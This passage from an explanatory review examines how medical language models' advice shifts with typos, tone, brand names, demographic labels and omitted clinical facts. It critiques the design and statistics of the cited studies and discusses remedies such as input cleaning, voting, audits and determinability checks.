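The nine figures could also be similar partly because each was calculated by subtracting the same estimate of resampling noise, which comes from a small number of re-runs. If that estimate was three points too low by chance, every edit would look three points worse than it was. Labelling errors by Llama-3-8B are less of a concern because they also affect the re-runs of the unedited message. They would inflate the results only if they were more common in answers to edited messages.

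A tester can check for such problems by adding a null edit, which puts the message through the same steps as the other edits without making the change. If a language model writes the edits, the tester can ask it to copy the message word for word. A null edit should add nothing to the resampling noise. If it adds five points, most of the upper-case effect is an artefact.

Gourabathina and colleagues also ran the test at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. The results are hard to use because the text and the table disagree. According to the text, the unedited baseline counts as 0% changed and the edits changed 24% of recommendations on average, but the table gives 24% for the baseline too. The gender swap also ranks first in the table, at 32.5% for self-management, compared with 25.5% for emphatic language, so the table doesn't confirm the ranking from the main test.

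### The same edits in conversation

In a further experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues asked for a diagnosis instead of advice, using 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams and some from dermatology. They did not add hedging or emphatic language because clinicians, not patients, had written these cases. They presented each case in four ways: as the original vignette, as one question and answer between a doctor and a patient, as a longer conversation, and as a summary of that conversation. GPT-4 wrote both sides of the conversations.

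All seven remaining edits lowered accuracy in all four formats, by 5.2 to 9.1 points. The average loss was 7.5 points for vignettes, 6.9 for the single exchange, 7.6 for longer conversations and 7.2 for summaries. The edits lowered accuracy about as much in plain vignettes as in conversations, so these figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' description of the problem as amplified in conversation.

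The similarity is more puzzling here than in the advice test. Re-running a prompt can make an answer better or worse, so noise alone shouldn't lower accuracy by 7 points across 1,333 cases. The simulated patient was GPT-4, instructed to answer in simple lay language, so if the edits went into the vignette, it would probably have removed most of the capitals and typos before the doctor's side received anything. Yet upper case lowered accuracy by 8.0 points in longer conversations, the same as in vignettes. The models may really be that fragile, or the baseline and edited cases may have differed in some other way. The paper doesn't report a null edit or a re-run of the baseline for this experiment, so we can't tell.

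### Women, men and guessed gender

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared results for female and male patients. With extra spaces in the prompt, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Across most edits, advice about seeing a clinician changed more for women, and the models more often stopped recommending visits that women needed. Self-management advice changed more for men, both in the baseline and after several edits, but the models wrongly told women to manage at home more often than they did men.

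These comparisons don't isolate gender, because the women and the men in the data had different illnesses. If the women's cases were closer to the borderline, the advice to them would change more for that reason. Changing only the patient's gender within each case avoids this problem. But in the forum example that Gourabathina and colleagues print, the model changed the gender of other people too. A woman describing a seizure becomes a man, her boyfriend becomes a girlfriend, and a nurse practitioner changes from "she" to "he".

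The researchers then removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess it. The best model was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. Even so, the models' advice differed between patients they guessed were women and those they guessed were men. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the oncology patients it guessed were female. This may reflect bias, but with the markers gone, GPT-4 had to guess gender from the rest of the case, including the illness. It may have guessed "male" more readily when a case looked urgent, and the urgency would then explain the gap in advice.

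### What other tests found

Research cited by Joshi (2026) in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* suggests that about 14% of health searches contain a typo. Joshi tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (a small medical model) on text with far more typos, affecting 10%, 30% or 50% of characters. The models classified the mood of tweets, classified medical abstracts and answered questions about clinical notes.

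With typos, the score improved or fell by less than 5% in 15 of the 24 combinations of model, task and typo level. Sound-alike words, such as "deed" for "did", did little harm in 17 of 24 combinations. Deleting words did more harm, and the score fell by more than half in 4 of 24. Joshi's best-known figure, that 151 of 270 comparisons were stable or better, counts the same answers several times under different scoring measures, so the counts out of 24 are a better guide.

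A higher score doesn't always mean a better answer, though. One of Joshi's abstracts was about gallbladder cancer, which the dataset classed as a digestive disease. The model classed it as a tumour, which is reasonable but counted as an error. When an edit garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the expected label and scored better because it had lost the most important word.

The word a typo falls in seems to matter more than the number of typos. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that looks up results of clinical trials. Lower case, brand names and abbreviations changed its share of exactly right answers by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, but typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. These differences make sense because the system can't look up a term it doesn't recognise,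 while lower case leaves the term intact. Looking up a table is very different from advising a patient, but this pattern is easier to explain than nine nearly equal effects.

Abbreviations do more harm when they are ambiguous. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026), ambiguous shorthand for drugs and conditions lowered safety scores more than disordered notes or missing entries did, for every method tested. However, as with doctors' invented abbreviations, the right response may be to ask what the shorthand means. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports that MedGemma performed poorly on the mixture of English and Hindi that people in northern India commonly use on WhatsApp. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test set for medical models, includes mixed-language text, misspelt medical terms and colloquial wording.

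Alkaeed's 2026 test compared the effects of replacing words and restructuring sentences in 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions. The test covered GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% on the original questions to about 96% after word replacement and 93–95% after restructuring. GPT-3.5's score for similarity to the reference answer fell from 92.1 to 89.1 after word replacement and to 87.2 after restructuring, while BioLlama3's fell from 95.9 to 93.3 and 90.5.

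This is weak evidence about advice, because neither measure counts changed recommendations. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss a negation, so a reply that says "no surgery" may be rated as similar to one that says "surgery". ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are designed to classify text, not write replies, so it is unclear what their high instruction-following scores mean. Alkaeed also cites an earlier test, RAmBLA, in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed the same after three character changes.

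### Brand names and memorised questions

Gallifant and colleagues used their drug pairs to replace generic names with brand names in 726 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. GPT-4o fell from 90.4% to 87.4%, or 21 fewer correct answers. Claude 3 Opus fell from 86.1% to 81.6% and Llama-3-70B from 76.6% to 69.7%, while Gemini 1 Pro gained 4 points. Some of the figures look wrong. GPT-3.5 supposedly scored 97.3% on the original questions, 5 points more than the much stronger GPT-4, so the results for the commercial models call for some caution. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

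The larger models correctly matched brand names to generic names over 97% of the time when Gallifant and colleagues asked them directly. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised test questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for runs of eight words from the questions and found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test set and 34% of the MedMCQA test set.

But scores fell more on MedMCQA than on MedQA, the opposite of what memorised wording alone would predict. Memorisation could still explain this, because MedQA questions are long and a model may recognise one after a single word has changed. Gallifant and colleagues also tested OLMo, a model trained only on Dolma, which lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. This is weak evidence, because OLMo scored 31% on MedQA and guessing among four options gives 25%. Better evidence comes from versions of Llama-3-8B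 with extra training that had topped a public medical leaderboard. They lost 14 to 15 points after the swap, while the original model lost 7, as would be expected if the extra training had taught them more about the test questions than about medicine.

### Models released in 2026

No test yet seems to isolate typing or tone in a model released in 2026. *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026) covers hedging and emphatic language and compares models with physicians, but it includes GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

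The closest test on recent models is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same cases in two formats. The constrained prompt told the model to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask a question, while the naturalistic prompt did not. Triage was correct 63.6% of the time with the constrained prompt and 70.1% with the naturalistic one. GPT-5.3 Instant, added later, rose from 72.9% to 81.5%. Recent models therefore still respond to how a tester presents a case, but the answer format changed along with the wording, so the results don't show whether the wording caused the gain. Whether typos still change current models' advice is unknown but easy to test, because the rules for adding typos, spaces and capitals take only a few lines of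 code.

### Possible explanations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A misspelt drug name breaks into pieces that rarely occur together in the training text, so the model has less data to draw on. Gourabathina told MIT News that medical training datasets are "usually cleaned and structured", unlike real patients' writing. The drug-name results fit this explanation, since the median generic name appears 136,682 times in Dolma and the median brand name 698 times. The upper-case result fits less well, because upper case changes nearly every token yet had the smallest effect on self-management advice of the nine edits. The evidence so far is indirect. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training otherwise identical models on clean and messy text, or by checking whether rare brand names reduce accuracy more than common ones.

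Models might also treat tone as a sign of severity, in which case emphatic messages should get more care and hedged messages less. The figures from *The Medium is the Message* suggest that hedged messages get more care, and they show no clear direction for emphasis. They don't rule out the explanation, because the emphatic edit also made the oncology texts about 15% longer, more than any other edit. Gourabathina and colleagues measured the sentiment of the edited texts, but their tool scored the same words in the oncology texts at −0.74 in normal type and −0.94 in lower case. A better test would keep the length fixed and ask the model to rate symptom severity before and after the edit.

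Third, style may give the model clues about who is writing. Models do adjust their answers when the prompt states who is asking. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline included its brand name 35.3% of the time for patients and 16.5% for clinicians. That difference is in vocabulary, though, and a stated role is a much stronger clue than a few hedges. The guessed-gender experiment shows that advice varies with the model's guess, but the model guessed after researchers removed gender markers, not after they changed the tone. To test the full explanation, a researcher would need to show that hedging changes the guess, and that the advice changes only when the guess does.

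### Cleaning the input and voting

A developer could correct a message before the model receives it. Removing extra spaces and capitals is mostly safe. Correcting spelling is riskier, because it can turn a badly misspelt "hydroxyzine", an allergy drug, into "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug. Asking the patient to confirm the corrected drug name would be safer. Tests of the correction step need to include unedited messages as well as edited ones, since it may introduce errors into messages that had none.

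Another option is to have a model answer several paraphrases of the message and combine the answers. Joshi suggests something similar but does not test it. If a model undertriaged a case 20% of the time and its errors on different paraphrases were independent, the majority of five answers would be wrong only about 6% of the time. Errors on the same case are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

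Taking the majority answer from repeated runs lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong, as ChatGPT Health was on the asthma case. If each answer has a 12.5% chance of being right, as it did there, a majority of five will be right less than 2% of the time.

A developer who is mainly worried about undertriage could use the most urgent of the five answers instead of the majority answer. If a model undertriages emergencies 20% of the time and its errors are independent, this method would miss an emergency only when all five answers did, about once in 3,000 cases. But it would also increase overtriage. If each answer has a 10% chance of sending a patient with a cold to the emergency department, at least one of the five will do so 41% of the time.

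## Swapping the patient's demographic details

Changing "man" to "woman" in the warfarin message should leave the advice unchanged, because a bleed inside the skull is dangerous for either patient. The same change should alter the advice in a message from a 25-year-old about lower abdominal pain, because a woman of that age may be pregnant. A tester who swaps demographic details must decide for each case whether a different answer would be biased or medically justified.

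### One case in many versions

Studies usually use matched pairs, as audits of employers and landlords do. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, put a short header above each case giving the patient's gender, race, age group, income, English proficiency and place of residence. They changed one header item within each pair and kept the clinical text identical. A tester can rerun a model with one word changed, whereas nobody can observe how a doctor would have treated the same patient if she had been white. If the model's answers differ by more than they do across repeated runs of the same prompt, the changed word caused the difference, though the design can't show why.

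A tester who varies several attributes can change one at a time or run every combination. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran every combination of sex, ethnicity (Han Chinese or minority), education, income and health insurance. Each attribute had two values, which made 2⁵ = 32 versions of each case. This approach takes more prompts, but it can reveal effects that cancel out or disappear in an average.

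The measured effect also depends on which versions are compared. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a case containing 33 different patient descriptions with a version containing none, while McCalla and colleagues compared Black, Asian and Latine patients with White ones. Suppose a model recommends a mental-health assessment for 20% of patients without a racial label and 25% of patients with any racial label, including "White". Comparing Black patients with unlabelled ones would show an increase of five percentage points, but comparing them with White patients would show no difference. A test should therefore include both an unlabelled version and one labelled with the majority group.

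### Stated attributes and hints

All the studies in this section state the patient's attributes outright. Real patients usually give a chatbot indirect clues, such as a name, a dialect, a mention of the shelter where they sleep, or a question about what a visit costs without insurance.

Explicit labels are easier to interpret than names or dialect because the tester knows exactly what changed. A name can suggest race, age, religion and social class together, and dialect changes the wording of the whole message, which may itself affect the advice, as the previous section discussed. But labels may miss bias, because a developer may have trained the model to be careful when a prompt mentions race openly, and that training may not carry over to a prompt that only hints at it. McCalla and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' psychiatric treatment plans got worse when the prompt stated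 or implied the patient's race, while the diagnoses stayed fairly stable.

Some details state one thing about a patient and suggest another. "Uninsured" states the patient's insurance status and suggests a low income. A header in perfect English that says the patient speaks limited English tests the model's response to that description, not to how the patient would write. Before testing names, a tester should ask human readers what each name suggests to them. The tester can then run the same case with a name, with an explicit label, and with both, to see whether the name and the label have the same effect.

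### When a different answer is correct

Sex, age and ancestry can change how likely a disease is before the doctor has heard any symptoms. The symptoms and test results then raise or lower that probability. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times L$$

where $p_0$ is the share of such patients who have the disease, $L$ is how many times more common the findings are in people with the disease than in people without it, and $p$ is the resulting probability.

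Demographic details should affect recommendations mostly in uncertain cases. Suppose that, among people with a certain complaint, 2% of women and 1% of men have a disease, and that doctors order a scan when the probability is above 5%. If a patient's findings are five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, the probability rises to 9.3% for a woman and 4.8% for a man, so a model that recommends the scan only for the woman is right. If the findings are 100 times as common, the probabilities are 67% and 50%, and a model that recommends the scan for only one of them is wrong.

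A difference in advice is justified if it meets three conditions: a clinician can name the medical fact behind it, such as a possible pregnancy or a higher rate of an inherited disease; nothing else in the case has already settled that fact; and the fact is important enough to change the decision in the direction the model chose. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with African ancestry, so ancestry can be a reason to test for it. But a racial label is only a rough guide to ancestry, and it stops mattering once the blood test result is back. Other racial differences in advice fail the first condition because the supposed fact is false. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds.

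Income, housing and insurance seldom change the diagnosis, but they can change which plan will work. A man with a head injury who sleeps outdoors can't rest at home while a relative watches him for warning signs. A model may have good reason to suggest a different arrangement for him, but he needs a head scan as urgently as anyone else with the same injury. It therefore makes sense to score urgency and practical arrangements separately.

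### Screening cases by keyword

Testers with hundreds of cases often use a program to remove those in which sex matters. *Sense and Sensitivity*, the September 2026 benchmark from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), includes its word list in an appendix, covering pregnancy and reproductive anatomy, genitals, conditions such as endometriosis, cancers such as prostate cancer, hormones, and procedures such as hysterectomy. Cases containing any of these words get no gender edit, which left 59 of 100 cancer cases and 166 of 195 forum posts to edit.

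Many of those exclusions are sensible, since a test can't simply turn a woman with ovarian cancer into a man. But some of the words are too broad:

| Word on the list | What it should catch | What else it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| ultrasound | Pregnancy scans | Scans for gallstones or a clot in the leg |
| period | Menstruation | "Over a period of two weeks" |
| cervical | Disease of the cervix | Neck injuries ("cervical spine") |
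| thyroid | Hormonal conditions | Any patient who has ever had a thyroid problem |

If the program also matches parts of words, "period" removes patients with periodontal (gum) disease.

The list also misses cases in which sex may matter. One of the benchmark's examples, which contains none of the listed words, is a 19-year-old woman with mild fatigue and a haemoglobin level of 11 g/dL. The usual lower limit is about 12 for women and 13 for men, so the same result is further below normal in a man. Another blood test settles the diagnosis here, so the swap shouldn't change the exam answer, but without that test it might affect how thoroughly a doctor looks for a cause. In another example, the record gives a woman's cancer as "invasive ductal carcinoma", the most common type of breast cancer, which isn't on the list either. The program would catch the case only because the record also mentions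 a lumpectomy.

Adding more words won't fully solve this, because sex often matters through something the text leaves out. A message about lower abdominal pain may not mention pregnancy, which is why a doctor would ask about it. Needless exclusions shrink the test set, but missed cases are a bigger problem because they can make good medical judgment look like bias.

A word list works better as a first sort, after which clinicians can read both versions of each case and write a reference answer for each version. Cases in which the two answers differ are still useful because they can show whether the model changes its advice when it should. A model that ignored sex altogether would pass every test for unwanted differences but miss an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding.

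### Who gets more care, and who gets different care

The largest study of demographic labels, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. It analysed more than 1.7 million answers from nine models, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. The models recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, without clinical justification. Unnecessary care can harm these patients, as can the undertreatment that people who worry about bias often expect. Invasive procedures carry risks, and an unnecessary emergency visit may cost a patient a day's wages.

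Later studies used fewer cases or narrower tasks. For instance, *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nursing plans for a single patient. The table compares the designs of these later studies with that of *Beyond Accuracy*, which put demographic phrases in front of exam questions.

| Study | Cases and versions | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Levartovsky and colleagues | 100 digestive cases in 34 versions, with four questions about each | Ten models, run in June 2025 |
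| Liu and colleagues | 19 emergency and outpatient cases in 32 versions, 25 runs each | Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k, Baichuan2-turbo |
| Bai and colleagues | One cardiac patient in 96 versions, 100 runs each | GPT-4, run in August 2025 |
| McCalla and colleagues | 1,152 vignettes about eating problems, one run each | Ten, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | 150 exam questions with six demographic phrases | Six, including GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B |
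| Wang and colleagues | 78 questions about childhood obesity, three runs each | Seven, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 |

In the digestive cases, the clearest differences were in referrals for mental-health care. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the unlabelled patient, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.49 times for low-income patients and 1.48 times for unemployed patients. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a referral rate from 10% to about 14%, or from 50% to 60%. Unhoused patients of every race had higher odds, so housing status had an effect that race alone doesn't explain. Levartovsky and colleagues compared the answers with those for the unlabelled case, not with a clinician's decision, so the odds ratios don't show which referrals were unnecessary. Mental illness is more common among people without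 housing, and some of them may benefit from an assessment. But a referral can lead a doctor to attribute symptoms of bowel disease to the patient's mental state.

Liu and colleagues found smaller differences in treatment advice. The three Chinese models recommended referral to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients, 1.1 points more often for ethnic minorities and 0.8 points more often for patients with low incomes. The insurance effect was significant in 16 of the 19 cases and came mainly from Qwen. Liu and colleagues interpret it as a possible refusal to treat people who can't pay. Recommendations for advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, did not differ significantly by any of the five attributes.

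Diagnoses changed more, but without a consistent direction. In 11 of the 19 cases, demographic details affected how highly the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. When the case was acid reflux, for example, the models ranked reflux higher for women and a blood clot in the lungs higher for men. The largest difference, which an average over many cases could hide, was for a patient with panic attacks. Qwen included the right diagnosis among its top three in 98.3% of runs when the patient had only a primary education, but in 30.8% when the patient had been to university.

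In the nursing study, GPT-4 wrote 9,600 plans for a heart patient who became upset after a nurse failed to insert a drip. Plans for older patients were 62% more likely to include family support and 33% more likely to include pain management, but less likely to include training for the nurse. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely to recommend changes to the patient's surroundings. Almost every plan included emotional support. Two experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans and gave them an average of 4.47 out of 5. They rated plans for urban patients slightly higher for completeness but slightly lower for safety. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since an older patient may need more help from relatives, but the patient's age seems irrelevant to whether the nurse needs training.

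### The eating disorder results

McCalla and colleagues report by far the largest effects. When a vignette clearly described anorexia nervosa, the models diagnosed it almost every time, whatever demographic details were in the header. In ambiguous vignettes, where the patient might have had anorexia, depression or something else, the models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latine patients and 24.8% of White patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients, 25.4% of White patients, 15.6% of Black patients and 7.4% of Latine patients. Living outside a city made no significant difference to either diagnosis.

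Black patients were 2.5 times as likely to get a diagnosis of depression, a very large gap for identical symptoms. The abstract's "over 6 times more likely" comes from an odds ratio (6.09), not a ratio of probabilities.

The models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients overall, but the excess came entirely from women. The ten models combined diagnosed depression in none of their 720 answers about White women, so all of the White patients' depression diagnoses must have been in men, at a rate of about 50%. When McCalla and colleagues analysed race and gender together, Black men had about half the odds of White men (0.48), or a rate of roughly a third, so a study that varied only race, with male patients, would have reached the opposite conclusion. For the average among Black patients to reach 62%, about nine in ten Black women must have received the diagnosis.

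A result of zero across ten such different models is surprising. GPT-3.5 and the smallest Mistral model diagnosed depression in more than half of all ambiguous vignettes, but never in a White woman. The header may have caused this, or there may have been an error in assembling the vignettes, such as slightly different clinical text in the White women's cases. McCalla and colleagues have published all 1,152 vignettes, so other researchers can check.

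The results also do not match a single stereotype. The models diagnosed anorexia more often in high-income patients, which fits the familiar image of a thin, well-off White girl, but they diagnosed it less often in women than in men overall, and most often in Asian patients. The ambiguous cases had no reference answer, so it is unclear which groups got the better diagnosis. In one printed example, the patient is withdrawn, has little appetite and denies being preoccupied with weight, so depression looks more plausible than anorexia.

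### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how clear the cases were. As the scan example showed, even a small difference in prior probability can tip an uncertain case, while strong findings outweigh it. The eating disorder study fits this pattern. It found no visible differences in clear cases and very large ones in ambiguous cases, so a test made up of textbook cases will probably find little bias. Ambiguity alone doesn't make the large differences correct, because the known rates of depression would also have to vary across race and gender in the same strange way as the diagnoses.

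The answer format and the temperature setting can enlarge an effect. McCalla and colleagues asked for only one diagnosis, in a prompt that named depression and anorexia among its examples, at a temperature of 0.1. A temperature that low exaggerates small preferences. For a choice between two answers, the odds at temperature $T$ are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$, which is 10 in this case. If a label raises the probability of a depression diagnosis from 45% to 55% at temperature 1, it raises it from about 12% to 88% at 0.1, and the odds ratio grows from 1.5 to about 55. The study's odds ratios are therefore comparable with those from the digestive cases only if the settings match. McCalla and colleagues repeated some vignettes at temperature 0 and got the same diagnosis 97.5% of the time, but they did not test the higher temperatures that chatbots often use.

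Asking a model to compare two patients can also lead it to report a difference between them. Instead of using matched pairs, Wang and colleagues described two healthy ten-year-olds who differed only in, say, family income, and asked which was more likely to become obese. When both children also had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 comparisons. Most models also chose the Black or Hispanic child in most comparisons with a White child. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, but the prompt stated that all other conditions were equal, so a good answer might be that the risk is equal or can't be determined. When the same models advised on a single child without demographic details, they rarely mentioned group differences. ChatGPT, Gemini and GLM never did, and Grok had the highest rate, at 22%.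 A direct comparison shows which associations a model has learned, but not whether they affect its advice to a particular patient.

Training data may explain some differences between models. In the obesity study, Western models tended to assign higher risk to rural children and Chinese models to urban children, although all the prompts were in English. Liu and colleagues suggest that the referrals of uninsured patients reflect the economics of Chinese hospitals. They contrast their findings with an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant racial difference in referrals. ChatGPT Health's triage likewise showed no significant effect of race or sex.

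A null result is informative only if the study could have detected an effect. Levartovsky and colleagues had 1,000 answers per question for each description, enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points from a rate near 50%. Liu and colleagues had 22,800 answers on each side of every comparison and could detect a difference of little more than one point, so their null result for imaging rules out a large average effect in those cases. But their answers came from only 19 cases, and the 9,600 nursing plans came from one. Running a case more often gives a more precise result for that case but doesn't show how the model would treat patients with other illnesses.

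Repeated runs do help to measure noise. *Beyond Accuracy* reports a 20.3% rate of changed answers from models at a temperature of 0.7, but doesn't subtract the resampling noise. Most of MedGemma's classifiable changes (47 of 68) were towards more aggressive care, which resembles the pattern in the study by Omar and colleagues, but without a noise estimate we can't tell how many of these changes were due to the demographic phrase. The researchers recorded ten runs of each question, so they may already have the data to estimate the noise.

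Published studies probably also overstate how common bias is. Wang and colleagues cite a review in which 93.7% of studies that examined demographic disparities in medical models found gender bias and 90.9% found racial or ethnic bias. These percentages include studies that reported a difference of any size, and researchers who find no difference may be less likely to publish.

### Delete, ignore or audit

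One proposed remedy is to remove demographic details before the model receives the message. If two patients' messages are then identical, the model can't treat them differently except by chance. *Sense and Sensitivity* provides some evidence on this remedy, because one of its edits removes every sign of gender. With that edit, accuracy fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three decisions. GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a patient should see a clinician fell from 96.4% to 88.1%, slightly lower than when the patient's gender was swapped (89.6%). Its accuracy on self-management rose from 85.2% to 86.7%, the only improvement.

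Missing medical information does not easily explain these losses, because the word list had already removed most cases in which gender clearly mattered. The rewriting may have confused the models, for instance by calling a single patient "they", although physicians' accuracy on the gender-edited cases fell by at most 2.4 points. A null edit would help separate these explanations. The results show no sign that removing gender makes the advice more accurate.

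Deleting demographic details also leaves hints of them in the remaining text. In *The Medium is the Message*, advice still varied with the gender that models inferred from that text. A program can discriminate even without race as an input. McCalla and colleagues describe a widely used program that allocated extra care based on past spending, which it treated as a measure of need. As a result, it gave Black patients lower priority than their illness warranted. Deleting details can also make advice unsafe, for example if the prompt omits that a patient could be pregnant, or impractical, if it omits that a patient has no home.

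A second option is to keep the details and instruct the model to ignore them. None of the studies described here measured whether this works, and Levartovsky and colleagues list their use of a single uniform prompt as a limitation. A fair test would need cases where the attribute is irrelevant, to see whether the instruction reduces differences beyond the resampling noise, and cases where it matters, to see whether the model still gives different advice. An instruction to ignore sex might work well for the head injury and badly for the abdominal pain. Telling the model to use a demographic detail only if it can name the medical reason would probably be safer, but that also needs testing.

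The remaining option, which Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both favour, is to keep the demographic details and audit the results. The studies in this section show that audits can find differences, but none followed a system after an audit to see whether patients got better care. An audit of real use would need to compare errors, such as missed emergencies and unnecessary procedures, as well as recommendation rates, because equal rates can be wrong when two groups have different needs. To compare errors between groups, the clinic has to record the same demographic details that deletion would remove.

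On this evidence, keeping clinically useful details and auditing for errors is easier to defend than deleting the details, at least for sex and age. The case for keeping a racial label is weaker, because a blood test or a question about family history usually gives the doctor better information. Whichever policy a clinic chooses, it will have to repeat the audit when the model changes. The two Claude versions that McCalla and colleagues had tested were no longer available by the time they ran their temperature check.

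## Leaving out clinical context

Medical advice can depend on a patient's sex or housing status, as well as on medicines, past illnesses and the timing of symptoms, which real patients often leave out of a first message. An omission edit deliberately removes such a fact from the prompt. The right response may stay the same if the remaining facts are enough for a decision.

### Building an omission edit

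The tester starts by listing the facts in the message. The man who hit his head is 52, didn't pass out, hasn't vomited, feels fine apart from a lump, and takes warfarin and no other medicines. For each fact, a clinician judges whether changing that fact alone could change the advice. If the message doesn't mention whether he passed out, he should still go to the emergency department, because taking warfarin is reason enough. If it doesn't mention his medicines, the advice depends on what they are.

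The tester then removes one fact at a time and fixes the right response to each version.

| After the removal | Right response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No value of the missing fact would change the advice | Answer | The message mentions warfarin but not whether he passed out: emergency department |
| The missing fact could change the advice, and the patient can safely take a minute to reply | Ask | The message doesn't mention medicines: ask whether he takes a blood thinner |
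| The missing fact could change the advice, but even a short delay could be dangerous | Advise urgent care and ask meanwhile | "My chest has felt tight since breakfast", with no age or history: call an ambulance, then ask about heart disease |

Removing facts one at a time can miss the effect of facts that support the same recommendation. If the man takes warfarin and also passed out, either fact is a reason to go to hospital, so removing just one doesn't change the recommendation. The tester also needs a version that leaves out both.

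Researchers can have people judge the importance of clinical details before or after removing them. In *CLExEval* (2026), clinicians ranked the clues to the diagnosis in 40 cases and then removed the strongest ones step by step, producing five versions of each case. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) describes a check after the edit, in which human raters score the removed information as essential, helpful or irrelevant to the answer.

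Cutting text automatically is a poor way to remove clinical context. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. Afrasyab, a physician, then checked 33 of the shortened messages. Only 19 lacked information that the model needed, and the other 14 were still answerable. Seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where expressing uncertainty would be inappropriate. In 24 of the messages, the text broke off mid-word, a sign of missing information that a forgetful patient's message would not contain.

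The same study shows how such an edit can make reasonable answers look like reckless guesses. Afrasyab removed the patient's story from multiple-choice exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". On MedMCQA, models chose one of the other options 86% to 92% of the time, but MedMCQA questions are short, and a reader can often answer them without the story.

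Deleting a word also doesn't always remove the fact from the message. If the man with the head injury writes that a clinic checks his clotting every month, a reader can guess that he takes a blood thinner. Someone has to check the edited message for such clues, and a language model may not be a good choice for this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models compared an original document with an edited one. The test used F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Models scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding added passages, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deleted passages. A program that compares the two texts word by word will find every deletion, but it can't tell whether the remaining words reveal the fact.

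### When the missing facts don't matter

A case is determinable if no possible value of the missing facts could change the decision. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, make this exact by using clinical scoring systems, in which doctors add up points for a patient's findings and act if the total reaches a threshold. Giving every missing item its lowest possible number of points produces the lowest possible total, $S_{\min}$. Giving every missing item its highest number produces $S_{\max}$. With a threshold of $\theta$, the case is determinable if

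$$S_{\min}\geq\theta \quad\text{or}\quad S_{\max}<\theta$$

and undeterminable if $S_{\min}<\theta\leq S_{\max}$. In other words, both totals have to fall on the same side of the threshold.

Their main example is CHADS₂, a score for the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a past stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

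| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Aged 80 (1), heart failure (1), no diabetes (0) | Hypertension (1), no heart failure (0), no diabetes (0) |
| Missing | Hypertension (0 or 1), past stroke (0 or 2) | Age (0 or 1), past stroke (0 or 2) |
| Possible total | 2 to 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Decision | High risk, whatever the missing values are | Depends on the missing values |

Each patient has three known items and two missing ones, so counting the missing items doesn't distinguish them. A doctor using this score needs no more information about Patient A, but does need more about Patient B. One question may be enough, because a past stroke would raise Patient B's total to at least 3, and an age of 75 or more would raise it to at least 2. If the first answer adds no points, the doctor has to ask the second question too.

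### A relevant fact that isn't enough

Watanabe and colleagues used pairs like this one to test whether models judge a case by how many relevant facts it contains. They built eight pairs from each of 15 scoring systems, 120 in all. The model had to choose which case in each pair contained enough information for the decision.

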